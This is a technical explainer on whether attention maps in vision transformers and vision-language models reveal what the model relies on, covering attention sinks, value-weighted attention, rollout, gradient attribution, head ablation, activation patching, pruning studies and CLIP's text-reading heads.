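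The choice of layer also matters. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a study of only the last layers would miss nearly all of the 100 heads with the highest gaze scores, because most are in layers 20 to 28 of 36 and only a few weak ones are in the layers after 30.

Averaging over heads can hide the ones whose attention shifts with the question. When the question is about region 2, heads B and C in the example both peak there, but the average of all three heads puts 0.33 on region 1 and only 0.23 on region 2 because head A's weights are large. Kang and colleagues found that averaged maps in LLaVA-1.5-7B were sparse and noisy, while two single heads in layer 14 consistently marked the right object. Combining a few well-chosen heads did help. The average score for outlining objects across ten VLMs rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five.

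Photographs have a central bias because the main subject is often near the middle. Suppose region 1 is the centre of the image and contains the relevant object in 80% of photographs. Head A, which always attends to region 1, would put an average of 0.73 of its attention on the relevant region, against 0.60 for head B. It would beat head B whenever the object was in region 1 more than about 65% of the time. A good check is to score each attention map against the object's outline from a different photograph, because a head with a fixed bias toward the centre will score almost as well on the wrong outlines as on the right ones. The gaze score avoids this problem by making every region the relevant one equally often.

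With so many heads, some will also score well by luck. If a dog filled 10% of a photograph and each of 1,152 heads peaked at a random patch, about 115 would peak on the dog. On average, one head would peak on the dog in three such photographs in a row. Real heads have consistent biases, which can make such runs longer, so researchers need many images to choose heads and different images to test them. Kang and colleagues chose their heads on training images and tested them on others. Gandikota and Bau chose theirs on an existing collection of comics and tested them on 500 newly generated strips. But their cutoff of 100 heads is also the number at which redirection worked best on those test strips, so the size of the set reflects the heads' effect as well as their attention.

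## Why can a high attention weight have little effect?

A high attention weight has almost no effect on the model's answer if the value vector it multiplies is irrelevant to that answer. Other layers can further weaken the relationship between the attention map and the answer. Earlier layers change what a token represents before it reaches the head, and later layers can leave the head's output unused or cancel it.

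### What one patch adds to an answer

An image classifier scores each label with a dot product between the class token's final vector and a learned vector for that label. A VLM scores the possible next words in the same way. Let u be the learned vector for "dog", with length 1 for simplicity. If the head is in the last layer, its direct share of the score for "dog" is

u · outputᵢ = u · Wₒ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (u · Wₒ vⱼ)

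The last step works because multiplying by Wₒ and taking a dot product are both linear, so one can do them patch by patch and add the results. The contribution of patch j is therefore

cⱼ = aᵢⱼ pⱼ, where pⱼ = u · Wₒ vⱼ

The number pⱼ is obtained by multiplying the patch's value vector by the output matrix and projecting the result onto the direction of the answer. It is positive if the patch's content raises the score for "dog" and negative if the content lowers that score. The formula leaves out the last layer's MLP and the normalisation before the classifier, which rescales the whole vector.

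Suppose a head reads three patches of a photograph with a dog and a cat in a room:

| Patch | Weight | Projection on "dog" | Contribution | Head's total if it can't read the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.67 |
| Dog's ear | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Cat's tail | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.74 |

The three contributions add up to 0.57. The wall is by far the brightest patch on the map, but its contribution is the smallest in size. Nearly all of the support for "dog" comes from a patch with less than a third of the wall's attention weight.

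The last column shows what happens when the head can't read a patch. The softmax divides that patch's weight among the other patches in proportion to the weights they already have. Without the wall, the ear's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.67 and the head's total nearly triples. So the wall adds almost nothing to the score, but it keeps weight away from patches that would add more.

Moving an amount of weight δ from patch j to patch k changes the head's total by δ(pₖ − pⱼ). If all the value vectors are equal, all the projections are the same number p, and the total is Σⱼ aᵢⱼ p = p because the weights sum to 1. The head would then write the same vector wherever the map was brightest. Real value vectors are never quite equal, but those of similar patches can come close.

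The choice between two labels depends on the difference between their scores. A patch that adds the same amount to both, such as 0.6 to "dog" and "wolf", therefore doesn't change which of the two scores higher, even if that amount is large.

### Weighting attention by the values

A map can include part of this calculation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the weight with the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

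‖aᵢⱼ Wₒ vⱼ‖ = aᵢⱼ ‖Wₒ vⱼ‖

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many of BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator, a token that marks the end of a paragraph, although changing these weights made no difference to the model's word predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight a separator received, the shorter its transformed value vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the two cancelled each other out. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The researchers take this to support an older suggestion that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect.

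Rarer words also had longer value vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but attention weights hardly varied with word frequency (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of words like "the" by giving them shorter value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

However, this measure ignores the direction of the vector. If the wall's transformed vector had length 10 and was nearly perpendicular to the direction of "dog", the wall would score 7, while the ear, with a vector of length 3, would score 0.6. The correction would then make the map worse. It also doesn't help when all the value vectors are equal, because the corrected map then has the same shape as the attention map. The measure is most useful for finding tokens whose value vectors are close to zero.

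### Attention sinks in the background

Vision transformers have a counterpart to BERT's separator token among their image patches. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed bright spots in blank areas of the attention maps of DINOv2, the successor to DINO. The original DINO's maps have no such spots, which is one reason they look so much like gaze. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2.4% of the patch tokens had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that resembled their neighbours.

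Darcet and colleagues suggested that the model learns to recognise patches with redundant content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified aircraft types with 17.1% accuracy from an ordinary patch token, 79.1% from a high-norm token and 87.3% from the class token. High-norm tokens also held less information about their position, which a linear model could recover from 22.8% of them, compared with 41.7% of ordinary tokens.

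The remedy in "Vision Transformers Need Registers" was to add registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. DINOv2 and two other kinds of ViT no longer produced the high-norm patch tokens when trained with registers.

A replication, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), found that the pattern varies more than this account suggests. A bright spot on an attention map does not always correspond to a high-norm token. DINOv2-Large, for example, had a dominant bright spot with no matching high-norm token. Small models can also have high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP-B, an encoder trained to match images with captions, had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

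Their results also limit the claim that these tokens store global information. The claim held for the three standard ViTs in which they found clear high-norm tokens. But in PVT, which reduces the patch grid in stages, image classification was more accurate from ordinary tokens than from high-norm ones (69.3% against 63.5%).

An attention sink is a token that draws much attention but carries little information about its own place in the image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested by intervention whether the weight on a sink has any effect. In an OpenCLIP model, they found that fewer than ten neurons in one MLP were consistently active at the high-norm patches. They took a small set of such neurons, copied their highest activation to a chosen patch and set it to zero elsewhere. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved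 to the new patch. They could even arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

When Jiang and colleagues set these neurons to zero everywhere, the sinks vanished and the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. So the model's accuracy did depend on the sinks. The researchers then gave every head one additional key and value to attend to, both averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. The added vectors were the same for every photograph, so they couldn't carry information about any particular one.

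This means the model needed the sink mainly as a constant. It could classify images without whatever image information its high-norm tokens stored, so the fact that a linear classifier can read information from a network's tokens doesn't show that the network uses it. Jiang and colleagues call the method preliminary and report this test for one model on one task.

A constant can matter by adding the same vector to every image or by taking up weight that would otherwise go to other patches, as the wall does in the example. An observation by Darcet and colleagues points to the second effect. In OpenCLIP, the high-norm tokens stood out clearly in the keys and queries but not in the values, as if the value matrix filtered them out. They based this on inspecting maps and left the explanation to future work.

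Sinks in an image encoder also show up in the attention maps of a VLM. Jiang and colleagues averaged the attention from the answer token to the image tokens in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B and found bright spots where the encoder had high-norm tokens. When they moved the high norms into an extra token added to the encoder, without retraining, the spots disappeared. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single score moved by more than a point. A change in the attention map that looks like a shift in gaze can therefore have little effect on how well the model answers.

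### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on language models argued about the same problem in 2019, before the vision transformer. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier used the average to produce the answer. Because there was only one set of attention weights between the words and the answer, those weights were more likely to explain the decision than the weights of any one head in a ViT.

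Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input, and the other was the change in output when they left the word out. For film reviews, the attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the changes from leaving words out.

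They then shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, which often hardly changed the prediction. The exception was hospital notes in which the model had detected diabetes, where shuffling changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words were decisive. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but kept the output nearly the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative ones "was", and the model gave the same score with both.

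*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), by Serrano and Smith, used a more direct test. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. In the vast majority of cases it did not. They called the single-weight results tentatively positive, but many removals made no more difference than removing a random word.

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that calculates them. They had also searched for new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

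- They trained models with equal weights on all words. On one set of news articles the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any manipulation. In some cases they varied so much that the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace looked less surprising.
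- They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights and 0.863 with equal ones.
- They trained a single model to imitate the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. On film reviews it scored 0.905, as good as the original, but its weights were poor guides for the simpler network, which scored only 0.700 with them.

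The learned weights contained information about which words mattered, but another model could reach the same predictions with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They advised caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

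*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticizes the imitation test, arguing that a model that has to repeat the original's mistakes will tend to exploit the same patterns and so end up with similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce different attention in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may therefore be easier to change without consequences in classification than in tasks where the answer depends on a particular passage.

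The logic of Jain and Wallace's experiments also applies to images. If many value vectors have similar projections, attention weight can shift among them with little effect on the output, whether the vectors come from words or patches. Jain and Wallace's numbers come from text, so new experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in a ViT. Their diabetes result suggests that it should happen less when the evidence is in one place, as when someone asks a VLM about a single panel of a comic strip.

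The objection about detached weights also applies here. Forcing a head's attention onto a new region may combine weights and values in a way the model never would by itself. It would be easy to give a head equal weights on all patches and see whether anything changes before interpreting its map.

### When a patch token no longer stands for its patch

Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler encoder that transforms each word separately. With this encoder, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to 0.65 on film reviews, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on a question-answering task that requires two facts. They argue that a BiLSTM's vector for one word may contain information from the whole text, so highlighting that word is misleading about which words the model used.

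Patch tokens mix information in the same way. Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier on one ordinary patch token per image, chosen at random from the output of the largest DINOv2 model. It picked the correct label out of ImageNet's 1,000 for 65.8% of images. Although some of those patches would have shown the object, a random patch often falls on the background.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for language models in 2020, is meant to trace tokens in late layers back to the patches they came from. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer and assumes that half of each token's new vector comes from its old one and half from the tokens it attends to. It then multiplies the resulting matrices through the layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used this method to make the picture they published for their original ViT.

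For example, in a two-layer model, the class token might give 0.8 of its last-layer attention to a lawn token and 0.2 to a dog token. The last-layer map then favours the lawn by four to one. But in the first layer, the lawn token had given 0.9 of its attention to the dog token and 0.1 to itself, while the dog token attended only to itself. Under rollout's assumption, the lawn token is now 0.45 dog and 0.55 lawn. The class token takes 0.40 from the lawn token and 0.10 from the dog token, so its shares of the original patches are

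dog: 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.28

lawn: 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22

Rollout therefore slightly favours the dog, but it ignores the value vectors, so a sink that adds nothing keeps its full share. It also assumes the same half-and-half split in every layer, whatever the actual lengths of the vectors, and leaves out the MLPs. The formula doesn't use a label, so it gives the same map for "dog" and "cat".

### What later layers do with the output

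The contribution formula is exact only for the direct path from a head to the answer. A head in layer 9 of 12 writes into a vector that three more layers will read and change. If it adds 0.57 in the direction of "dog" and a later MLP responds by writing −0.50 in the same direction, only 0.07 remains. A head's output also has no effect if it lies in a direction that later layers don't read and that is perpendicular to the direction of every answer. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) adds that later components can compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one.

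A head whose projections are all zero can also matter a great deal if later heads use its output to decide what to read. The heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that find the panel with the requested shape seem to work this way, since they supply the panel's location and other heads read the letter there.

Gradients can take later layers into account. The gradient of the score y with respect to an attention weight, ∂y/∂aᵢⱼ, is the rate at which y changes when that weight increases slightly and all later layers are recomputed. For the direct path from a last-layer head, the gradient equals pⱼ, so multiplying it by the weight gives exactly the contribution aᵢⱼpⱼ. For an earlier head, the gradient also includes the effects of the head's output through later layers.

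Chefer, Gur and Wolf built a method on this in 2021. They start from the score for one label and use a fixed rule to pass relevance back through the network. In each layer they calculate

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇A contains the gradients for the attention weights, and R contains the relevance that reaches them. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the plus sign means setting negative products to zero. The identity matrix I accounts for the part of each token that the layer passes on unchanged. The method then multiplies the layers' matrices together, as in rollout. Because the gradients are computed for one label, the map for "dog" can differ from the map for "cat".

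Several problems remain. Setting negative products to zero hides evidence against a label, such as the cat's tail in the example. A gradient describes the effect of a small change and can mislead about a large one, such as removing a patch. It also treats each weight as if it could change alone, although the weights must sum to 1. If all value vectors are equal, weight times gradient is proportional to the weight, so the result looks like the attention map even though moving the attention would change nothing. Like rollout, the final map describes the network as a whole rather than one head.

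To compare maps, Chefer, Gur and Wolf used a patch-removal test. It masks the image step by step, starting with the part that the map ranks highest, and records the model's accuracy each time. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly, and it should fall more slowly when the lowest-ranked parts are masked first. This is a better test than checking whether the map looks sensible, because it involves the model's output. But an image with large holes is unlike anything in most training sets, so part of the drop may come from the holes. The test can also fail to detect evidence that appears twice. If either of two dogs in a photograph is enough for the label, masking one of them may change nothing.

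Newer work doesn't always apply this kind of test. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens out of the image, the overlap between OpenCLIP's last-layer attention map and the object's outline rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but classification accuracy stayed the same. The map matches the object more closely, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to what the model uses.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues did measure the output. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP imitates, often misclassifies an object when someone has written the name of a different object on it. The text misled CLIP in 50.5% of about 1,000 such photographs. When they masked the text in the image, this rate fell to 7.6%, so the model had clearly depended on those patches. They then left the text visible and moved the high-norm tokens onto it, which lowered the rate to 7.5%. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, moving these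 tokens had also drawn the class token's attention to their new positions. An attention map of CLIP after the move would therefore probably be brightest on the text, even though the text had lost most of its influence.

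## What does removing a head test, and what does it miss?

To find out whether a head affects a model's answer, researchers remove the head's whole output, or change only where it attends or what it copies, and run the model again on the same image. The narrower the change, the more closely it tests the claim that the model uses the head's attention to a particular region.

The results can differ widely. In a hypothetical head in the last layer of an image classifier, the class token gives 0.8 of its attention weight to the dog, 0.1 to the lawn and 0.1 to the sky. The model has learned that dogs often stand on grass, so the projection of the value vectors on "dog" is 6 for the lawn but only 0.1 for the dog and 0 for the sky. The head therefore adds 0.68 to the score for "dog", with 0.60 from the lawn, 0.08 from the dog and nothing from the sky.

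| Change to the head | What it then adds to "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| Set its output to zero | 0 |
| Replace its output with its average over many images | 0.50 |
| Block its attention to the dog | 3.00 |
| Redirect its attention to the sky | 0 |
| Give the dog patches new values with a projection of 0 | 0.60 |

Removing the head costs 0.68, and anyone who has seen its map might credit the dog. But the dog's own content supplies only 0.08.

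### Removing the whole head

Ablation can replace a head's output with zeros, with its average over many images (mean ablation) or with its output on another image (resample ablation). Zeroing the output also removes anything the head adds to every image. Here the average is 0.50, so mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only the 0.18 particular to this photograph. Resample ablation gives later layers an output the head actually produces, but the result depends on the other image, so a stable estimate requires averaging over many other images.

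Ablation removes everything the head does, whichever replacement a researcher picks. If accuracy falls, the model depends on something in the head's output, but that could come from the dog, the lawn or a constant, so the drop doesn't show that the head's attention to the dog matters. If accuracy stays the same, the head isn't necessary while everything else is intact, but it may still be doing something.

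### Blocking and redirecting attention

Attention blocking leaves the head in place but stops it from attending to chosen tokens. Gandikota and colleagues set those tokens' scores to the lowest possible number before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The softmax redistributes their weight to the other tokens, so the lawn's weight in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A change after blocking can therefore come from the missing region or from the extra weight elsewhere. Blocking other patches with a similar share of the weight would help distinguish these two causes.

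If blocking the head's attention to the region makes the answer wrong, and blocking its attention to other patches doesn't, the model depends on this head reading the region's tokens. If the answer stays correct, the model doesn't need the head to read those tokens directly, but it may still get the same information through another head or another token.

Redirecting a head also sets where its attention goes. Gandikota and Bau add a number δ to the scores of the image tokens in the target panel and subtract δ from those in the other panels. Adding δ multiplies a token's exponentiated score by e^δ, or about 22,000 if δ is 10. They leave the text tokens' scores alone, but the softmax makes the weights on text and image tokens sum to one, so text loses weight when the target gains it. With δ at 10, a head with 0.20 of its weight on text, 0.10 on the target and 0.70 on other panels ends up with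 more than 99.9% on the target, which leaves almost none on the text.

Successful redirection is more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy. General damage to a model can easily make an answer wrong, but it is unlikely to produce a correct description of panel 4 whenever the researcher redirects the heads to panel 4. Success shows that changing what these heads read is enough to change which panel the model describes, but not that the model normally relies on them. When redirection fails, other heads may have outweighed the redirected ones, or later layers may have been unable to use the unusual combination of attention weights and values.

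### Patching queries, keys or values

Activation patching can change one part of a head at a time. Gandikota and colleagues copy activations from a source run into a target run in their experiments with shapes and letters. They choose the letters so that the model's answer depends on which information the patch carries over. The model gives the source's letter if the patch carries over the source's answer, but gives the letter at the source's location in the target image if the patch carries over only the location.

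They applied this to the colon at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Replacing the queries of 32 heads there made the model answer with the letter in the source's panel in 74.0% of cases, against 0.0% for random heads from the same layers. Replacing the image values leaves the attention weights as they are:

new output = old output + Σⱼ aⱼ (new vⱼ − old vⱼ)

This patch made the model give the source's letter from the target's panel in 93.7% of cases. So the queries of these heads determine which panel they read, and their values carry the letter. The same patch had almost no effect when applied to the heads that match a shape to its panel.

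Patching can only detect information that differs between the two runs. If both photographs show a dog, swapping a head's values between them may change nothing, even if the model needs that head to recognise dogs.

### Necessary or sufficient?

Patching can test whether a head is necessary or sufficient, given a clean run that gives the right answer and a corrupted run that doesn't. Noising copies the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, and the head is necessary if the model then fails. Denoising copies the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the head is sufficient if this alone brings back the right answer.

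Noising and denoising can find different components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit in which a head reads the word "Nobel" and a neuron combines its output with the word "Peace". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the word embeddings, because the circuit needs them all. Denoising finds only the neuron, because none of the others is enough by itself.

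When heads are redundant, noising is the test that misses them. Suppose heads A and B both attend to the dog and each write a signal of 4. A later MLP adds 5 to the score for "dog" if the total signal is at least 3, and the score for "cat" is always 2. With both heads, the signal is 8 and the model answers "dog". If a researcher removes only A, B still supplies 4 and the MLP still adds 5, so the score for "dog" doesn't change. Removing only B has the same result. Removing both lowers the score for "dog" to 0, and the model answers "cat".

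Suppose a model answers "dog" if either of two heads signals that there is a dog in the image. Removing one head leaves the answer unchanged, so single-head ablation would class both as useless, even though the model needs at least one of them to answer correctly. Denoising would find both heads, because copying either one's output from a run with a dog into a run without one is enough to make the model answer "dog".

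Removing random groups of heads also shows that A and B matter. For each run, the researcher tosses a coin for every head and removes it on tails. Half of the runs without A also lack B, so the model fails in 50% of them, but it never fails in a run that keeps A. For a head with no role, the failure rate is 25% whether the head is removed or kept. The 50-point gap therefore identifies A, and the same comparison identifies B, without the researcher having to guess which heads form a pair.

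The gap shrinks to 25 points with three redundant heads and to about 0.2 points with ten. Removing half the heads of a real model would also ruin its performance for unrelated reasons, so the groups have to be smaller. If each run removes a random 10% of heads, about 100 of 1,000 runs will remove A, and only about 10 of those will also remove B. Researchers have used group ablation on video transformers.

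Gandikota and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, but between routes through different tokens. The table shows how often the model kept its correct answer.

| What the model has to pass on | Blocking route 1 | Blocking route 2 | Blocking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter, which the 32 heads read at the colon (1) or the tokens just before it read (2) | 88.2% | 96.4% | 2.6% |
| The panel's location, which goes from the shape's name to the colon directly (1) or through the tokens between them (2) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 25.3% |
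| The place reached in a list, which the model finds at the last letter (1) or at the comma after it (2) | 91.4% | 98.6% | 18.2% |

The 32 heads are not necessary for the task, so removing them alone would have suggested that they hardly matter. But they are sufficient in the sense that, when the researchers blocked all other heads' attention to the image except at the shape's name, the model still gave the right letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the 32.

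The model kept 98.5% of its answers when every head at the colon was blocked from attending to the image, a smaller loss than from blocking only these 32. Since the model barely depends on image attention at the colon, some of the 12-point loss from blocking the 32 is probably a side effect of the intervention.

### How a test can go wrong

Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, may give later layers an input they never received in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score text, describes it as out of distribution by construction. In OpenCLIP, for example, adding a constant was enough to undo the damage from zeroing the neurons behind the attention sinks. Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, reduces this risk. Some risk remains because the head may never produce its average output. For example,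 a head that always writes either +4 or −4 can average 0 but never writes 0.

Later components can also compensate for a removed head. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points to backup components that are normally inactive but switch on when a researcher changes an activation. This differs from redundancy, where both heads are already active. For example, head A might normally add 4 to the score while a later head B adds nothing. If B adds 3 when A is ablated, the score falls by only 1. Normalisation can hide an effect too, because removing one head's output changes the length of the residual vector and therefore how much everything else in it is rescaled.

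One remedy is to hold later components at their original values during the intervention. Gandikota and colleagues used this to show that the panel location affects the answer through the 32 heads' queries at the colon. When they patched a new location into the shape's name but held those queries fixed, the model gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases. With random heads held fixed instead, the model answered according to the new location in 86.5% of cases.

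Control heads should come from the same layers as the tested ones, because a head in layer 2 can affect every later layer, while a head in the last layer can affect only the final output. Gandikota and colleagues replace each tested head with a random one from its own layer. Gandikota and Bau draw their controls from layers 20 to 35, and using a different pool raised the controls' success rate from 14.6% to 38.6%. When researchers block heads from attending to the image, I think the controls should also match the tested heads in total image attention, because blocking changes little in a head that puts only 2% of its attention there.

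Finally, accuracy can be too coarse a measure. If ablation lowers the score for "dog" from 5 to 2.1 and "cat" stays at 2, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model's margin has fallen from 3 to 0.1. Averages can also hide effects that help on some images and hurt on others. Looking at the wrong answers can help too. When Gandikota and colleagues cut off the panel's location, 39.8% of the errors were the letter in the leftmost panel, compared with 25% expected by chance. This suggests that the model could still read letters but had partly fallen back on a default position.

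### What the pruning studies found

Kadem and Zheng credit zero ablation of heads to Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019). *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* tested an English–French translation model and BERT. Removing one head at a time from the translation model's encoder changed translation quality significantly for only eight of the 96 self-attention heads, and four of those removals improved it. In most layers, a single head was enough if the rest of the model stayed intact. But leaving only one head in the last layer that connects the decoder to the encoder lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points from 36.05.

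Michel and colleagues then removed heads from all layers together. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. Most heads seemed dispensable when removed one at a time, but each model still needed more than half of its heads to avoid that drop, as one would expect if many heads are redundant.

To choose the order, they multiplied each head's output by a variable ξ, normally 1, and calculated how strongly the model's error L responds to a small change in it:

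importance = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ|

The absolute value stops positive and negative effects from cancelling. Ranking heads this way worked better than ranking them by single-head ablation. It would still miss heads A and B in the example, because a small change in either leaves the total signal above 3.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) chose which heads to remove by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate and penalising open gates during training. On English–Russian translation, they removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. Heads with a recognisable attention pattern, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's object, were the last to be removed. Kadem and Zheng report the opposite, saying that this study found the neighbouring-word heads to be among the least important.

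The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so this was not an ablation of the original model. As the number of heads fell, some heads that attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. A retrained encoder can therefore translate with ten heads, but the other 38 may have contributed to the original model. Models trained from scratch with the same small number of heads did worse than the pruned ones, so heads that can be removed at the end of training may still have helped earlier.

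Newer studies focus less on how many heads a model can lose and more on what particular heads carry. Gandikota and colleagues rank heads on one set of image pairs, choose the number of heads on a second and report results on a third. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that pruning a simplified mathematical model can leave roughly one head per hidden feature, which may help explain why so many heads are removable. If real models behave similarly, the share of heads they can lose depends partly on how many spare heads their designers gave them.

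## In image encoders, do heads that look at the relevant region matter to the output?

Some do. The clearest case is a group of heads in CLIP that attend to written words. Removing them makes the model much worse at reading but hardly affects its object recognition. In other image encoders, the link between a head's attention map and its effect on the output is weaker, or researchers have measured only one of the two.

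### Finding a chirp in a chart

Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, examined where each head looks and whether it matters to the output, for every head in a ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads. The images were 100,000 artificial spectrograms, charts of a signal's strength at each time and frequency. Each contained a chirp, a tone whose frequency changes over time, along with axis labels, a title and a colour bar that were irrelevant to the task. The model had to predict the chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency.

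Bahador inspected the attention maps by eye. Some heads in layer 4 and layers 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp. In the first four layers, other heads were just as selective about irrelevant features. One head in layer 1 attended to the axis labels, numbers and titles, another to the colour bar, and several in layers 2 and 3 to edges or corners of the chart.

Bahador then set the query, key and value weights of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's mean squared error. Removing a head from the first three layers raised the error by 0.11% on average, while removing one from layer 6 raised it by 0.34%. The layers with chirp heads therefore matter more than those with label and corner heads, so attention patterns and effects on error roughly agree at the level of layers.

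The agreement may not hold within a layer. Only some heads in layer 6 attended solely to the chirp, yet the standard deviation of the error increase in that layer was just 0.02 percentage points. If that figure is the spread across the layer's 12 heads, as seems likely, removing a chirp head raised the error about as much as removing any other head in the layer. Depth alone could then explain the difference between layers.

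The maps also don't show where the class token attends, although the model makes its prediction from that token. Bahador left it out and averaged the attention of all the patch tokens. In a head whose patch tokens attend to the chirp, the class token may attend to something else. Even the larger effect is tiny, perhaps because other heads can do the same work, as Bahador suggests for the early layers. The chirp's position in each image is known, so a stronger test would measure how much each head's attention overlaps with the chirp and correlate that with the change in error, separately for each layer.

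### CLIP's text-reading heads

CLIP learns to match images with captions, and it classifies a photograph by choosing the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. It also learns to recognize written words, so written names often misled it in Jiang and colleagues' photographs. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible in five OpenCLIP image encoders. The smallest, ViT-B, has 144 heads.

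They first looked for where in the network the written word reaches the class token. They took photographs from ImageNet-100, a set with 100 kinds of object, and wrote a wrong label at a random place on each. After every layer, they trained one linear classifier to predict the object from the class token and another to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in all five models. Within the layers, attention tended to raise both accuracies and the MLPs tended to lower them.

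To find the heads that bring in the word, the researchers added text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that had contained little or none. They scored each head by the share of the class token's image attention that fell on the text:

T = sum over images of (Σ aⱼ over text patches / Σ aⱼ over all patches)

A few heads in ViT-B, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The classifiers' accuracy for the written word began to rise steeply only after the layers with these heads.

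The score has two weaknesses. Because the text was always at the bottom of the image, a head that attends there in every image would score highly even if it didn't respond to text. The score also divides by total image attention, so it can favour heads that hardly attend to the image.

However, the researchers used the score only to order the heads for testing. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they zeroed a head's contribution to the class token but left its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. They kept the change only if it improved accuracy on images with misleading text. The search ended when accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row produced no improvement. It selected 8 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in each larger model.

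The table shows how often the models recognised the object in photographs with misleading text. For comparison, Hufe and colleagues ran the unmodified models after using a text detector to find the words and a filter to blur them.

| Model | Unmodified | Selected heads removed | Text blurred instead | Effect of removing the heads on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | +0.6 points |
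| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | −0.2 points |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 points |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | −0.7 points |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | −0.3 points |

Blurring the text hides it from every head, so it shows roughly how much the models could gain. Removing the selected heads achieved between 67% (ViT-G) and 92% (ViT-B) of that gain. Most of the harm from the text therefore seems to pass directly from a few heads into the class token.

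The heads were chosen because removing them helped on this kind of image, so some improvement was guaranteed. But removing them also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs with real sticky notes. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy on one set of images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads found in the same way brought it back to 81.4%.

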